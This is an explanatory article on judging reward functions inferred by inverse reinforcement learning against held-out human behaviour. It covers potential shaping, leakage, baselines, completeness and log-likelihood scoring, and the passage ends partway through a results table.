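# Judging inferred reward functions by held-out human behaviour: measures and baseline comparisons in inverse reinforcement learning

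## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers people's goals from a record of their behaviour. It expresses those goals as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, and assumes that the person acts to make the total of those numbers large over time. It is called inverse because in reinforcement learning a program starts with a reward function and learns how to collect as much reward as it can. Ng and Russell first formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses that include predicting taxi drivers' routes and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres.

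Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who only wants a machine to imitate someone can use any reward that leads to good imitation, while a scientist who wants to understand the person's motives needs the correct one. Neither can check an inferred reward against the true one, so the usual test is to set aside part of the recorded behaviour, infer a reward from the rest, and see how well a model built on that reward predicts or reproduces the part set aside.

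### A driver behind a lorry

Suppose a driver on a two-lane road comes up behind a slow lorry. The *state* is her situation at one moment: her speed, the gap to the lorry, and whether the oncoming lane is clear. An *action* is something she can do in that state, which for simplicity is either overtaking or staying behind. Her *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. If cameras record her in this state 100 times and she overtakes 80 times, her policy there is to overtake with a probability of roughly 80% and stay behind with a probability of roughly 20%.

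Her reward function r assigns a number to each step she takes, which may depend on the state s she is in, the action a she chooses and the state s′ where she ends up. Researchers often build r as a weighted sum of *features*, measurable quantities such as speed, closeness to the lorry or hard braking, and infer only the weights. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used driving as its example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The *return* of a stretch of driving is the sum of its discounted rewards.

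The driver's reward predicts whether she will overtake only when combined with an assumption about how she acts on it, such as how far ahead she looks, how often she makes mistakes, and what she expects the oncoming driver to do. This assumption is the *planner*, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. The simplest planner has her always take the action with the highest expected return. It is a poor fit for a driver who overtakes 80% of the time, because it allows a mixture of actions only when their expected returns are exactly equal.

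### The soft-optimal choice rule

Most IRL algorithms, Skalse and Abate note, rest on some form of noisy optimality instead. The standard form makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The probability that the driver takes action a in state s is exp(β Q(s,a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions available in s. Q(s,a) is the return she can expect if she takes a and then follows the planner's policy. The *rationality coefficient* β (beta) sets how closely her choices follow Q. At β = 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest Q.

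*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines two versions of the rule. In the "Boltzmann-rational" version, Q is calculated as if she will choose perfectly from the next step on. In the "maximal causal entropy" version, the calculation allows for randomness in her later choices. The two versions agree when only one real choice remains, as in the examples below.

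β has no settled psychological interpretation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists reached the same formula from a different interpretation, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) connects to the machine-learning one. In the economists' version, each action carries a "shock", a consideration that the driver knows about and the researcher does not, such as a passenger who has just begun to feel sick. If the shocks follow the type I extreme-value distribution, a driver who never makes a mistake produces exactly the soft-optimal probabilities. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the recordings whether the driver made random mistakes or acted on considerations missing from the data.

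### What an 80% overtaking rate reveals

Divide the probability of overtaking by the probability of staying, and the common denominator drops out:

0.8 / 0.2 = 4 = exp(β [Q(overtake) − Q(stay)])

So β times the difference in Q equals ln 4, or about 1.386. The 80% figure determines only this product, not β or the difference separately, and adding 100 to both Q values leaves it unchanged. A difference of 2 with β = 0.693 fits, and so does a difference of 4 with β = 0.347. In the second case, the driver sees twice the advantage in overtaking but is half as sensitive to it.

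Doubling the reward everywhere doubles every Q, and halving β cancels the change in every state. The original and rescaled models therefore make identical predictions on this road and any other, so no number of recordings can distinguish them. Researchers commonly set β to 1 and include the scale in the reward. For example, the formulas in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) contain no β.

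This ambiguity in scale is harmless as long as the reward is used with its β, but it leads to mistakes when researchers compare the sizes of rewards across people. If every weight is twice as large for one driver as for another, the first driver may care twice as much about everything, or may only be more consistent. Scale is the mildest case of a wider trade-off between the reward and the assumed planner.

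### Potential shaping

Knowing β exactly would still leave an ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can attach an arbitrary number Φ(s), a "potential", to each state and change the reward to

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which behaviour is optimal. The driver gains the discounted potential of each state she enters and loses the potential of each state she leaves. Along a whole drive these gains and losses cancel, apart from the two ends. She cannot affect the potential of the state she started in. The potential of the final state is zero where the task ends, and on an endless drive, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain, discounting shrinks its contribution to nothing. Every Q value in a state therefore drops by the same Φ(s), and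 the differences between actions survive.

A two-step example shows how much the reward can change without changing the behaviour. We set γ to 0.5, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short. If the driver pulls out, she receives a reward of −1 for the effort and risk and moves into the passing lane, then receives 8 one step later for the open road. If she stays behind the lorry, she receives 0, then 2 one step later for an undemanding drive. The episode ends after the second step in both cases. We then assign a potential of 2 to the starting state, 10 to the passing lane, 4 to still being behind the lorry a step later, and 0 to the end.

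| | Pull out | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, step 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Original reward, step 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Original return | −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Shaped reward, step 1 | −1 + 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0 |
| Shaped reward, step 2 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Shaped return | 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1 |

Pulling out is better by 2 under both the original and the shaped rewards, so with β = 0.693 both give an overtaking rate of 80%. But they describe very different preferences. Under the original rewards, she dislikes pulling out and does it to reach the open road. The shaped rewards imply that she enjoys pulling out itself and values the open road no more than being behind the lorry.

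More data would not help. Skalse and colleagues prove that even complete knowledge of a soft-optimal policy, with β given, determines the reward only up to potential shaping and one further operation, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while leaving the action's average reward alone. (If pulling out succeeds half the time, a reward of 8 for success and 0 for failure averages the same as 4 for either.)

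A driver who never erred would reveal even less, because a 100% overtaking rate shows only which Q is larger. Ng and Russell called the problem "degeneracy", and Arora and Doshi mention its extreme form, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally optimal and so fits whatever the driver did. The soft-optimal rule with a finite β at least excludes the zero reward, since under it she would overtake half the time.

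### Four ways of learning from recordings

Researchers compare IRL methods with one another and also with methods that skip the reward altogether.

Maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) assumes that the probability of a stretch of behaviour grows exponentially with its total reward. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, training adjusts the weights until the model's average feature totals match those in the recordings. For example, if the model driver brakes hard more often than the recorded drivers, the weight on hard braking goes down. Many policies could match those averages, and the method selects the most random one, along with a reward function that produces it. Where actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers use a "causal" variant because, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on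 Imitation Learning* (2018), the original version can favour policies that seek out unpredictable situations.

Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a classifier to distinguish human behaviour from a policy's behaviour, and trains the policy to produce behaviour that the classifier labels as human. The classifier contains a reward term and a separate term, γh(s′) − h(s), which can absorb potential shaping and keep it out of the reward term. They prove that the reward term can match the true reward up to a constant, but only under restrictive conditions: the true and learned rewards must both depend on the state alone, and every action must have a deterministic outcome.

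Behavioural cloning (BC) is ordinary supervised learning that trains a program to predict the action a person took in each recorded state. It produces a policy but no reward function, and it requires no assumption that the person is pursuing a goal.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) also trains a policy against a classifier, but only to obtain the policy. It trains the policy to match the human's distribution of states and actions, meaning how often each combination occurs, such as being twenty metres behind a lorry and braking. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the objective as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the policy's distribution and the human's, together with a bonus for randomness. Training leaves no usable reward because, as Fu and colleagues point out, the classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action once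 the policy's behaviour is indistinguishable from the human's.

### Three meanings of "this reward explains the behaviour"

A researcher who reports that an inferred reward explains someone's driving may mean that it predicts the driver's next action. In a situation the driver actually faced, the model assigns a high probability to what she did. The accuracy of this prediction depends on both the reward and the planner, and behavioural cloning can predict actions without using either.

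The researcher may instead mean that the reward generates similar behaviour, so that when the model drives for ten minutes, with each choice affecting the situations it faces next, its speeds, gaps and overtakes look like hers. Good prediction does not guarantee this. Ho and Ermon attribute the weakness of BC to compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the policy into a state that is rare in the recordings, where the next mistake is more likely. A cloned driver that follows the lorry a metre too closely soon reaches gaps at which no recorded driver drove, so the recordings don't show how to respond.

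Generating similar behaviour does not require a reward either, as GAIL shows. Researchers often score IRL methods by the quality of the actions they produce. Ho and Ermon therefore ask why, if the actions are the goal, a method should use considerable computation to learn a reward first.

Arora and Doshi argue, following Stuart Russell, that rewards carry over to new circumstances better than policies do. A small change in the environment can make a policy useless, but the goals behind it still hold, and a new policy can be derived from them. This is plausible for a person's real reward but much less secure for an inferred one. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and an inferred reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. As long as A is available, both rankings lead to A, so comparing the resulting behaviour reveals no error. If A becomes unavailable,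 the inferred reward leads to C, the outcome the person likes least.

Potential shaping can cause similar problems. In the overtaking example, suppose a researcher has stored the shaped numbers as rewards for actions, with 2 for pulling out and 0 for staying. A new barrier then forces any car that pulls out to return immediately behind the lorry.

- With the original reward, pulling out returns −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 and staying returns 1, so the driver should stay.
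- With the stored shaped reward, pulling out returns 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 and staying returns −1, so a policy trained on it goes on pulling out.

The failure comes from reusing a shaped reward that was calculated for the old road, not from the shaping formula itself. When the shaped reward for pulling out is recalculated for the new outcome, with a potential of 4 instead of 10, it is −1, and staying is better by the same margin as before. Fu and colleagues describe this failure in general terms, and it is why they want rewards that depend only on the state. In their simulations, AIRL and GAIL imitated about equally well under the original conditions, so comparing imitation alone would not have shown that AIRL did far better once the conditions changed.

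Skalse and colleagues are more pessimistic about rewards that may depend on where an action leads. They prove that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment than in the old one, a reward can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give that action any average value there.

### Why human data need a substitute for the true reward

Prediction, generation and validity under changed conditions require different *dependent measures*, the quantities that an experiment records to compare methods. Prediction can be measured by the probability a model gave to the driver's actual choice, and generation by the distance in metres between a simulated car and the recorded one. Testing whether a reward stays valid under different conditions requires changing the conditions and observing what a newly trained policy does.

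Researchers can check inferred rewards more directly when the experts are artificial agents. Fu and colleagues trained their experts on a reward function they had chosen, hid it from the IRL method and then used it for scoring. Arora and Doshi describe one such score, the inverse learning error, which is how far the return of the policy derived from the inferred reward falls short of the expert's, with both returns calculated using the true reward. Comparing two reward functions number by number would mislead, since scale and shaping can make equivalent rewards look different, but researchers have built distances that ignore both.

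Nobody chose the human driver's reward function, so there is no known reward to compare the inferred one with. Asking her is of limited use because, as Gleave and colleagues observe, people may be unable to find their own reward by introspection in tasks involving human interaction. It is also doubtful that her behaviour comes from any reward function combined with the usual planner. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people often discount the future hyperbolically, so that the penalty for one more step of delay shrinks as the delay grows, whereas the standard model multiplies by the same discount factor γ at each step. People also respond to risk in ways that expected return does not capture. The assumed planner is therefore wrong to some degree in nearly every application, and its errors can end up in the inferred reward.

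That leaves the driver's recorded behaviour to judge the model by, and even a simple count of matching actions needs careful interpretation. Arora and Doshi warn that two policies may differ in a single state and still have very different consequences. A model that agrees with the driver in 99 of 100 situations scores 99%, even if its one different action could cause a collision with an oncoming car.

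## Choosing the held-out data and the models to compare against

A researcher who has recorded 40 drivers on ten drives each can hold out part of the recordings in several ways, and a good score means something different in each case.

| Held out | Familiar from training | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | The same drive, a few seconds earlier or later | The model can fill gaps in drives it has mostly seen |
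| Whole drives | The driver and the roads | It can predict this driver's next drive on known roads |
| Roads or traffic scenes | The drivers | Their inferred preferences carry over to new surroundings |
| Drivers | The roads | People are alike enough for one model to cover strangers |
| Later dates | Often both drivers and roads | Predictions hold up as seasons, traffic and habits change |

In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) used 23,137 choices that people made in 486 simple two-player games. They shuffled the choices, so a model predicting one person's move had usually been trained on other people's moves in the same game. Earlier work by two of the same economists held out whole games, which tests how well a model predicts play in games it was not trained on. This harder test matters more for inferred rewards, because a main reason for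 inferring them is the hope of using them in new circumstances.

Recent IRL studies use the harder splits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) held out 8 of 40 maps in a street-crossing game and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios in a highway game, with the same players in the training and test data. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) inferred rewards from the routes of Arctic cargo ships and tankers, training on 134 vessels and testing on 41 others. A second test used the final months of the recordings, mostly with vessels from the training set.

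When whole people are held out, a model that fits a separate reward to each person has no reward for the people it is tested on. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues handled this by using three voyages from each test vessel to estimate its preferences and leaving those voyages out of the scoring. This measures how well a model adapts to someone new from a small sample, which is easier than predicting someone it has no data on.

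### Leakage between training and test data

Random splits are especially risky when researchers cut a drive into short windows. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut each highway drive of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 five-second windows, inferred the driver's reward from 35 chosen at random and tested it on the other 15.

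Fifty five-second windows total 250 seconds, so in a 60-second drive they must overlap, and the average second appears in about four of them. If the windows start at equal intervals, the starts are 55/49 = 1.12 seconds apart, and each window shares 3.88 of its five seconds with the next. For a test window in the middle of the drive, the chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is 14/49 × 13/48, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, at least one neighbour is in the training data, which therefore include nearly four of the test window's five seconds.

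This is *leakage*, which means that information about the test answers gets into the training data. It makes every model look better, but it may help some more than others. A large neural network can memorise much of a drive, while a reward with a handful of weights can't, so the network may come out ahead only because of leakage. Leakage also weakens claims of robustness. Huang and colleagues report only a marginal decline from training to test conditions, but one would expect that when the training and test data share most of the same seconds of driving.

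Cutting the drive into twelve consecutive, non-overlapping windows would remove the shared seconds, but the same lorry would still be ahead in neighbouring windows. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *Uncovering variability in human driving behavior through automatic extraction*, encountered this problem when they searched German motorway recordings for similar traffic scenes. Consecutive video frames were so alike that the search returned long runs from a single vehicle, so they kept only the best match for each vehicle. Holding out whole drives avoids both problems.

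### Tuning on the test data

Test answers can also leak through the researcher's own decisions, such as choosing a model's settings by their test scores. Suppose we try 20 settings, each of which would predict 60% of actions correctly in the long run, and score them on 100 independent test decisions. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. If the settings' chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, so reporting its score would overstate the model's accuracy by about nine points.

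The usual remedy is to choose settings on a third portion of the data, the *validation set*, and keep the test set for the final score. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues reserved 20 vessels for validation. Kim and colleagues fixed their held-out maps and scenarios before evaluating anything, and chose settings on data from the remaining episodes.

A comparison can be unfair even with a clean validation set. If researchers try 20 settings of their own method but run a competitor once with its default settings, part of the difference in scores comes from the extra tuning.

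### Counting people instead of time steps

A camera taking ten frames a second records 600 actions in a minute of driving, but these are far from 600 independent pieces of evidence. If a model is wrong about how closely the driver likes to follow, it will repeat the same error in many frames.

A standard correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. With 40 people, 1,000 decisions each and ρ = 0.05, the 40,000 decisions carry as much information as about 785 independent ones. Recording more decisions per person could raise that to at most 40/0.05 = 800, whereas recording 80 people with 1,000 decisions each would double it. The unit for statistics is therefore the person when the claim is about drivers in general, but it is the drive when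 the claim is about one driver's future behaviour.

The choice of unit can also change which model wins. In this invented example, driver A has contributed most of the data:

| | Decisions | Model X correct | Model Y correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 900 | 80% | 70% |
| Driver B | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Driver C | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Average over decisions | | 76% | 70% |
| Average over drivers | | 53% | 70% |

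Model X predicts more of the recorded decisions, but Model Y is better for two of the three drivers and for the average driver.

The Arctic data show a milder version. Replacing a linear reward with a more flexible one raised the likelihood of held-out moves by 30.3% when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues averaged over decisions and by 50.9% when they averaged over vessels. Their abstract gives only the larger figure. Much of the benefit came from avoiding extreme failures. For the vessel that the linear reward predicted worst, the average probability given to its actual moves rose from 0.6% to 22%. (These are geometric averages, which a few near-zero probabilities pull down sharply.)

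### Reference models

Whether an average probability of 15% is good depends on the task. In the Arctic study, a ship can stay where it is or move to one of up to six neighbouring cells, so guessing uniformly among the available moves gives about 15%. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) predicts people's moves in 4-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses with 36 squares. The best network there also assigned people's moves an average probability of about 15%, but uniform guessing gives 2.8% on an empty board and 5.6% on a half-full one.

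Uniform guessing is the simplest *reference model*, a predictor whose score serves as a point of comparison for other models' scores. It should spread probability over legal actions only, because including illegal ones, such as sailing into the coast, would worsen its score and make the other models look better than they are.

Always predicting the most common action is often much harder to beat. In Kim and colleagues' highway game, players chose among five actions every 0.2 seconds. They did nothing in 79.4% of the held-out moments, so a program that always predicts "nothing" would be right that often. Behavioural cloning also scored 79.4%, and the best reward-learning model scored 71.8%. The paper doesn't list the constant prediction among its baselines, but its score follows from the reported action frequencies.

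Predicting that a person will repeat their last action is another strong baseline when time steps are short. If a driver changes her action once every ten steps, this rule predicts nine out of ten actions correctly without any information about her goals. All its mistakes fall on the steps where she changes action, so researchers can learn more by also scoring those steps separately.

Driving researchers also compare learned rewards with hand-written rules. Huang and colleagues compared theirs with a constant-velocity model and with standard traffic-simulation rules for following distance and lane changes. Beating such rules suggests that learning from the recordings was worthwhile, but the evidence is weaker if the researcher fits the reward to each driver and leaves the rules at textbook settings.

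Behavioural cloning receives the same description of each situation as the reward model. A *sequence model* also receives the history of the drive or voyage so far. In the Arctic study, the flexible reward gave the actual moves an average probability of 23%, behavioural cloning 28%, and two sequence models 39% and 44%. Much of the sequence models' lead probably comes from the extra information, since a ship's previous moves show which way it is heading. A researcher would have to give all the models the same inputs to measure how much the reward assumption itself lowers these probabilities.

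Differences in model flexibility can mislead in the same way. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues found that a model with a separate set of inferred preferences for each vessel beat a linear reward shared by all vessels. The vessel-specific model also used a neural network, so this result alone could not show that ships have hidden preferences. A shared reward trained with the same network did better than both.

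They also scored every model on the same 62,127 moves, excluding any that at least one model could not score. Otherwise, a model could get a better score by skipping difficult moves.

### What it means to lose to a neural network

If a model's reward and planner correctly described how drivers choose, no network with the same inputs could predict them better in the long run. So when a network predicts fresh data better, the model has missed some regularity, but the result doesn't show where the error lies. The reward may be right and the planner wrong, for example because the driver checks her mirror only every few seconds. The features may also be inadequate, or the fitting may have stopped too early.

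Kuperwajs and colleagues compared neural networks with a planning model that searches a few moves ahead, and used the gap in predictive accuracy to look for errors in the planning model. They trained 25 networks on 4-in-a-row games from a collection of 10.9 million, and stopped enlarging them when the test score levelled off. The largest network predicted 41.71% of human moves exactly. On geometric average, it gave the moves people made about 35% more probability than the planning model did. The researchers then used positions where the network was right and the planning model was wrong to design three extensions to the planning model. One extension, defensive weighting, closed about a tenth of the gap.

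The planning model was still useful despite its lower score because its parts correspond to things a player might do, such as overlooking a threat. The network's score provided an estimate of how predictable the moves were.

### Completeness

Fudenberg and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called *completeness*, the share of the achievable improvement that a model achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

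Suppose uniform guessing gets 60% of a driver's actions wrong, a reward model 45%, and the best possible predictor 40%. The reward model removes 15 of the 20 percentage points of error that the best predictor removes, so it is 75% complete.

A theory of strategic thinking predicted 49% of choices wrongly in one set of games and 44% in another, where people's choices were easier to predict. Guessing had an error of about 66% in both sets, and the best achievable errors were about 41% and 34%. The theory's completeness, meaning the share of the possible improvement over guessing that it achieved, was therefore nearly the same in both sets, at 68% in the first and 67% in the second.

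Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best achievable error with a *lookup table*, which predicts the average or most common response in the training data for each distinct situation. This works only when each situation recurs many times. In one of their tasks, people wrote down eight imaginary coin flips, and the models predicted the eighth from the first seven. There are 128 possible sequences of seven flips, and the researchers had about 164 examples of each. The table's mean squared error was 0.2441, against 0.25 for always predicting a 50% chance of heads. With only a tenth of the data, its error was 0.2592, worse than the 50% prediction, and completeness would have been meaningless.

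On a real road, exact speeds and gaps almost never recur, so the table would be nearly empty. Researchers can use behavioural cloning or a sequence model instead, but Fudenberg and colleagues point out that such a model may fall short of the best achievable prediction by an unknown amount. Any shortfall makes the model under test look more complete than it is. In the driving example, suppose the lowest achievable error is 20% but our best network has an error of 40%. We would report 75% completeness when the correct figure is 15/40, or 37.5%. If the network's error were 50%, we would report 150% completeness.

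In the Arctic results, the reward's completeness depends heavily on which models it is compared against. If we measure error by the average negative log-probability of the actual moves, uniform guessing scores 1.90, the flexible reward 1.49, behavioural cloning 1.26 and the better sequence model 0.82. The reward is then 64% complete with behavioural cloning as the best model, but 38% complete with the sequence model. In the highway game, completeness based on correct predictions is undefined if the naive model always predicts the most common action and behavioural cloning is the best model, because the two score the same and the formula divides by zero.

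A model can also score well because it is flexible. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a complementary measure, restrictiveness, which tests how well a model can fit made-up datasets. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports both measures for each model it considers. A reward model that could fit almost any driving pattern would have low restrictiveness, so its good fit to real drivers would be weaker evidence that it had captured something about them.

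*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) raises a related objection. Ordinary completeness uses only the best-fitting version of a theory, so two theories with the same formula and the same range of allowed parameters always get the same score, even if the best-fitting values are very unlikely under one of them.

### How consistently people choose

The best achievable error is rarely zero, because people don't always make the same choice in the same situation. The driver from the earlier example overtakes 80% of the time in one situation, so no model can average more than 80% correct predictions there. If she faces that situation twice and her choices are independent, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model can therefore predict her choice more accurately than her own previous choice does. With two possible actions, a researcher can calculate the accuracy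 limit from a measured agreement rate q as (1 + √(2q − 1))/2, which gives 80% for q = 0.68.

To measure variation between drivers, Siebinga and colleagues found 250 motorway scenes in which the surrounding vehicles had similar positions and speeds. Within three seconds, 10% of the drivers changed lanes, 25% slowed by more than 1%, and 65% did neither. Someone who knew only that a scene belonged to this group would do best to predict "neither" every time, and would be wrong in 35% of scenes.

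A model of an individual driver could do better than that 35%. Each scene came from a different vehicle, the drivers' own speeds varied, and the gaps to other cars differed by up to about 25 metres. A more detailed description of the scene would explain some of the variation, and knowledge of the driver would explain some more. An overtaking rate of 80% may mean that every driver overtakes four times in five, or that four drivers in five always overtake and the rest never do. Only repeated recordings of the same drivers can show which is true.

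The games data have the same limitation. In one set of games, even the lookup table, which pooled different people's choices, was wrong about 41% of the time. Its error fell to 27% when one action was much better than the others against an opponent playing at random. In a separate task about valuing lotteries, the table's squared error was 65.58 when Fudenberg and colleagues treated everyone alike and 55.45 when they sorted people into three groups by their earlier answers. The two tests used somewhat different data, but the lower error suggests that some of the apparent noise came from stable differences between people.

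### Confidence intervals, pairing and random seeds

Differences between people can also hide a real difference between models. Suppose Model X correctly predicts 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of five drivers' actions, and Model Y predicts 52%, 62%, 72%, 83% and 91% for the same drivers. Y scores two points higher on average. If we treat the scores as ten unrelated numbers, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about ±23 points. If we first subtract X's score from Y's for each driver, the interval is about ±0.9 points.

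The Arctic and road-game studies both made such *paired comparisons*. The flexible reward beat the linear one on 36 of the 41 test vessels, which would happen less than once in a million times if each were equally likely to win on every vessel. This count shows that the advantage is widespread but not how large it is, so the average difference and its confidence interval are also needed. A common way to calculate the interval is to resample whole people with replacement, recalculate the difference, and repeat thousands of times. Resampling individual time steps instead would make the interval far too narrow.

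Training also involves chance elements, such as a network's starting weights, which are fixed by a *random seed*. A different seed can produce a different reward from the same recordings. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. With three runs and roughly normal variation, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations in each direction, so readers who take "±0.02" for that interval may underestimate the uncertainty.

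Training a model with more random seeds does not increase the number of people in the sample. In the street-crossing game, Kim and colleagues' new model gave players' actions a higher likelihood than its closest competitor in 111 of 156 comparisons, which came from 52 players, each compared under three training runs. To draw a conclusion about people, a researcher should average the three runs for each player and use a sample size of 52.

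## Scoring the probability given to people's actual actions

A model of the driver behind the lorry assigns a probability to each action in each situation. In *one-step prediction*, a researcher takes each situation the driver actually faced and looks up the probability the model assigned to what she did next. The model's errors don't build up, because each prediction starts from the driver's real position.

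The *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) averages these probabilities on a logarithmic scale:

NLL = −(1/n) × [ln P(a₁|s₁) + … + ln P(aₙ|sₙ)]

Here n is the number of decisions, and aₜ is the action the driver took in situation sₜ. The score is in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave every recorded action a probability of 1 would score 0, one that gave each a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693, and one that gave each a probability of 0.1 would score 2.303. Taking exp(−NLL) converts the score back into a geometric average probability, the form used earlier for the Arctic ships and the 4-in-a-row moves.

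*Top-1 accuracy* is coarser. It is the share of moments at which the model's most probable action is the one the person took.

### Why the logarithm favours honest probabilities

Suppose the driver overtakes 80% of the time in some situation, and a model assigns overtaking probability q. The model's expected NLL is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

| q | Expected NLL | Top-1 accuracy | Average probability of the actual action |
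|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 80% | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 80% | 79% |

The expected NLL is lowest where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8, the true rate. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Top-1 accuracy is the same in all three rows. The ordinary average in the last column keeps rising as q approaches 1, so a researcher who used it would favour models that overstate the probability of the more common action.

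The logarithm prevents this by penalising confident mistakes heavily. Raising the predicted probability of overtaking from 0.8 to 0.99 reduces the loss by 0.21 nats each time the driver overtakes and increases it by 3.00 nats each time she stays behind.

A model is *calibrated* if, for example, actions to which it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. A calibrated model can still have a poor NLL. If a driver overtakes 80% of the time overall, a model that gives overtaking 80% on every road is calibrated, but it has a worse NLL than a calibrated model that gives overtaking a higher probability when the oncoming lane is clear than when it is busy.

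### Equal accuracy with unequal mistakes

Top-1 accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated sailor whose true reward they knew. The sailor crosses a grid as fast as possible, and sailing into the wind carries an enormous penalty. They compared a method that fits the reward by likelihood with one that minimises squared differences between policies and one that matches feature totals.

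In one pair of results, the likelihood method and the squared-error method each agreed with the sailor's best action in 93.91% of states, but the likelihood method earned −11.76, the same as the sailor, while the squared-error method earned −416. A version of the feature-matching method earned slightly more than the squared-error method, at −395, even though it agreed in only 85.4% of states. Most of the losses came from a few moves into the wind.

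NLL only partly fixes this. It penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to the action a person took, but ignores what the alternative would have led to. Both measures also weight each situation by how often the person encountered it, so rare, dangerous situations count for little.

### Which methods train on the score

Behavioural cloning usually trains a network to minimise NLL on the training data, so an NLL comparison tests it on the quantity it was trained to improve. Reward methods can also be trained this way. Ratia and colleagues adjusted the reward weights to make the sailor's moves as probable as possible under the resulting soft-optimal policy. AIRL and GAIL instead train a policy to produce behaviour that a classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrations, which doesn't directly maximise the probability of the action at each recorded step.

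Kim and colleagues studied two road games that show how much this matters. In the first, 52 people played 5,803 rounds in which they had 30 seconds to steer a figure across a series of roads. They could move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. In the second, 47 people played 4,089 rounds in which they drove along a three-lane highway among 35 other cars. They could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and 72% of the rounds ended in a collision. The researchers fitted a separate model to each player and scored it on the held-out maps and traffic scenarios.

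Their new method, SC-AIRL (for "state-conditional"), drops the usual assumption that people look equally far ahead in every situation. It has two stages.

1. AIRL learns one reward for the player, along with four policies. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number of future steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 in the crossing game) and uses a learned estimate for everything later.
2. The reward and the four policies are then frozen, and a small network called a *router* learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The model's prediction is the weighted average of the four policies' probabilities.

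The new method's final stage trains the router to minimise negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the player's actions, which is the same measure used as the score. Standard AIRL has no stage that trains on the score.

The baselines include a version with a single depth of foresight and Episode-AIRL, which keeps the same policy weights throughout a round. They also include Option-GAIL, a form of GAIL that switches between several policies, and a rule based on time to collision, the time left before a car would reach the player.

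| | Crossing: NLL | Crossing: top-1 | Highway: NLL | Highway: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.948 | 0.689 | 0.617 | 0.794 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 1.170 | 0.485 | 0.674 | 0.794 |
| SC-AIRL | 1.579 | 0.647 | 1.505 | 0.718 |
| Episode-AIRL | 1.656 | 0.617 | 1.742 | 0.675 |
| Single depth | 2.109 | 0.610 | 2.681 | 0.654 |
| GAIL | 14.22 | 0.460 | 5.761 | 0.611 |
| Option-GAIL | 15.54 | 0.363 | 15.35 | 0.172 |
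| Standard AIRL | 15.67 | 0.549 | 4.422 | 0.629 |
| Uniform guessing | 1.609 | 0.200 | 1.609 | 0.200 |
| Fixed action frequencies | about 1.27 | 0.414 | about 0.77 | 0.794 |

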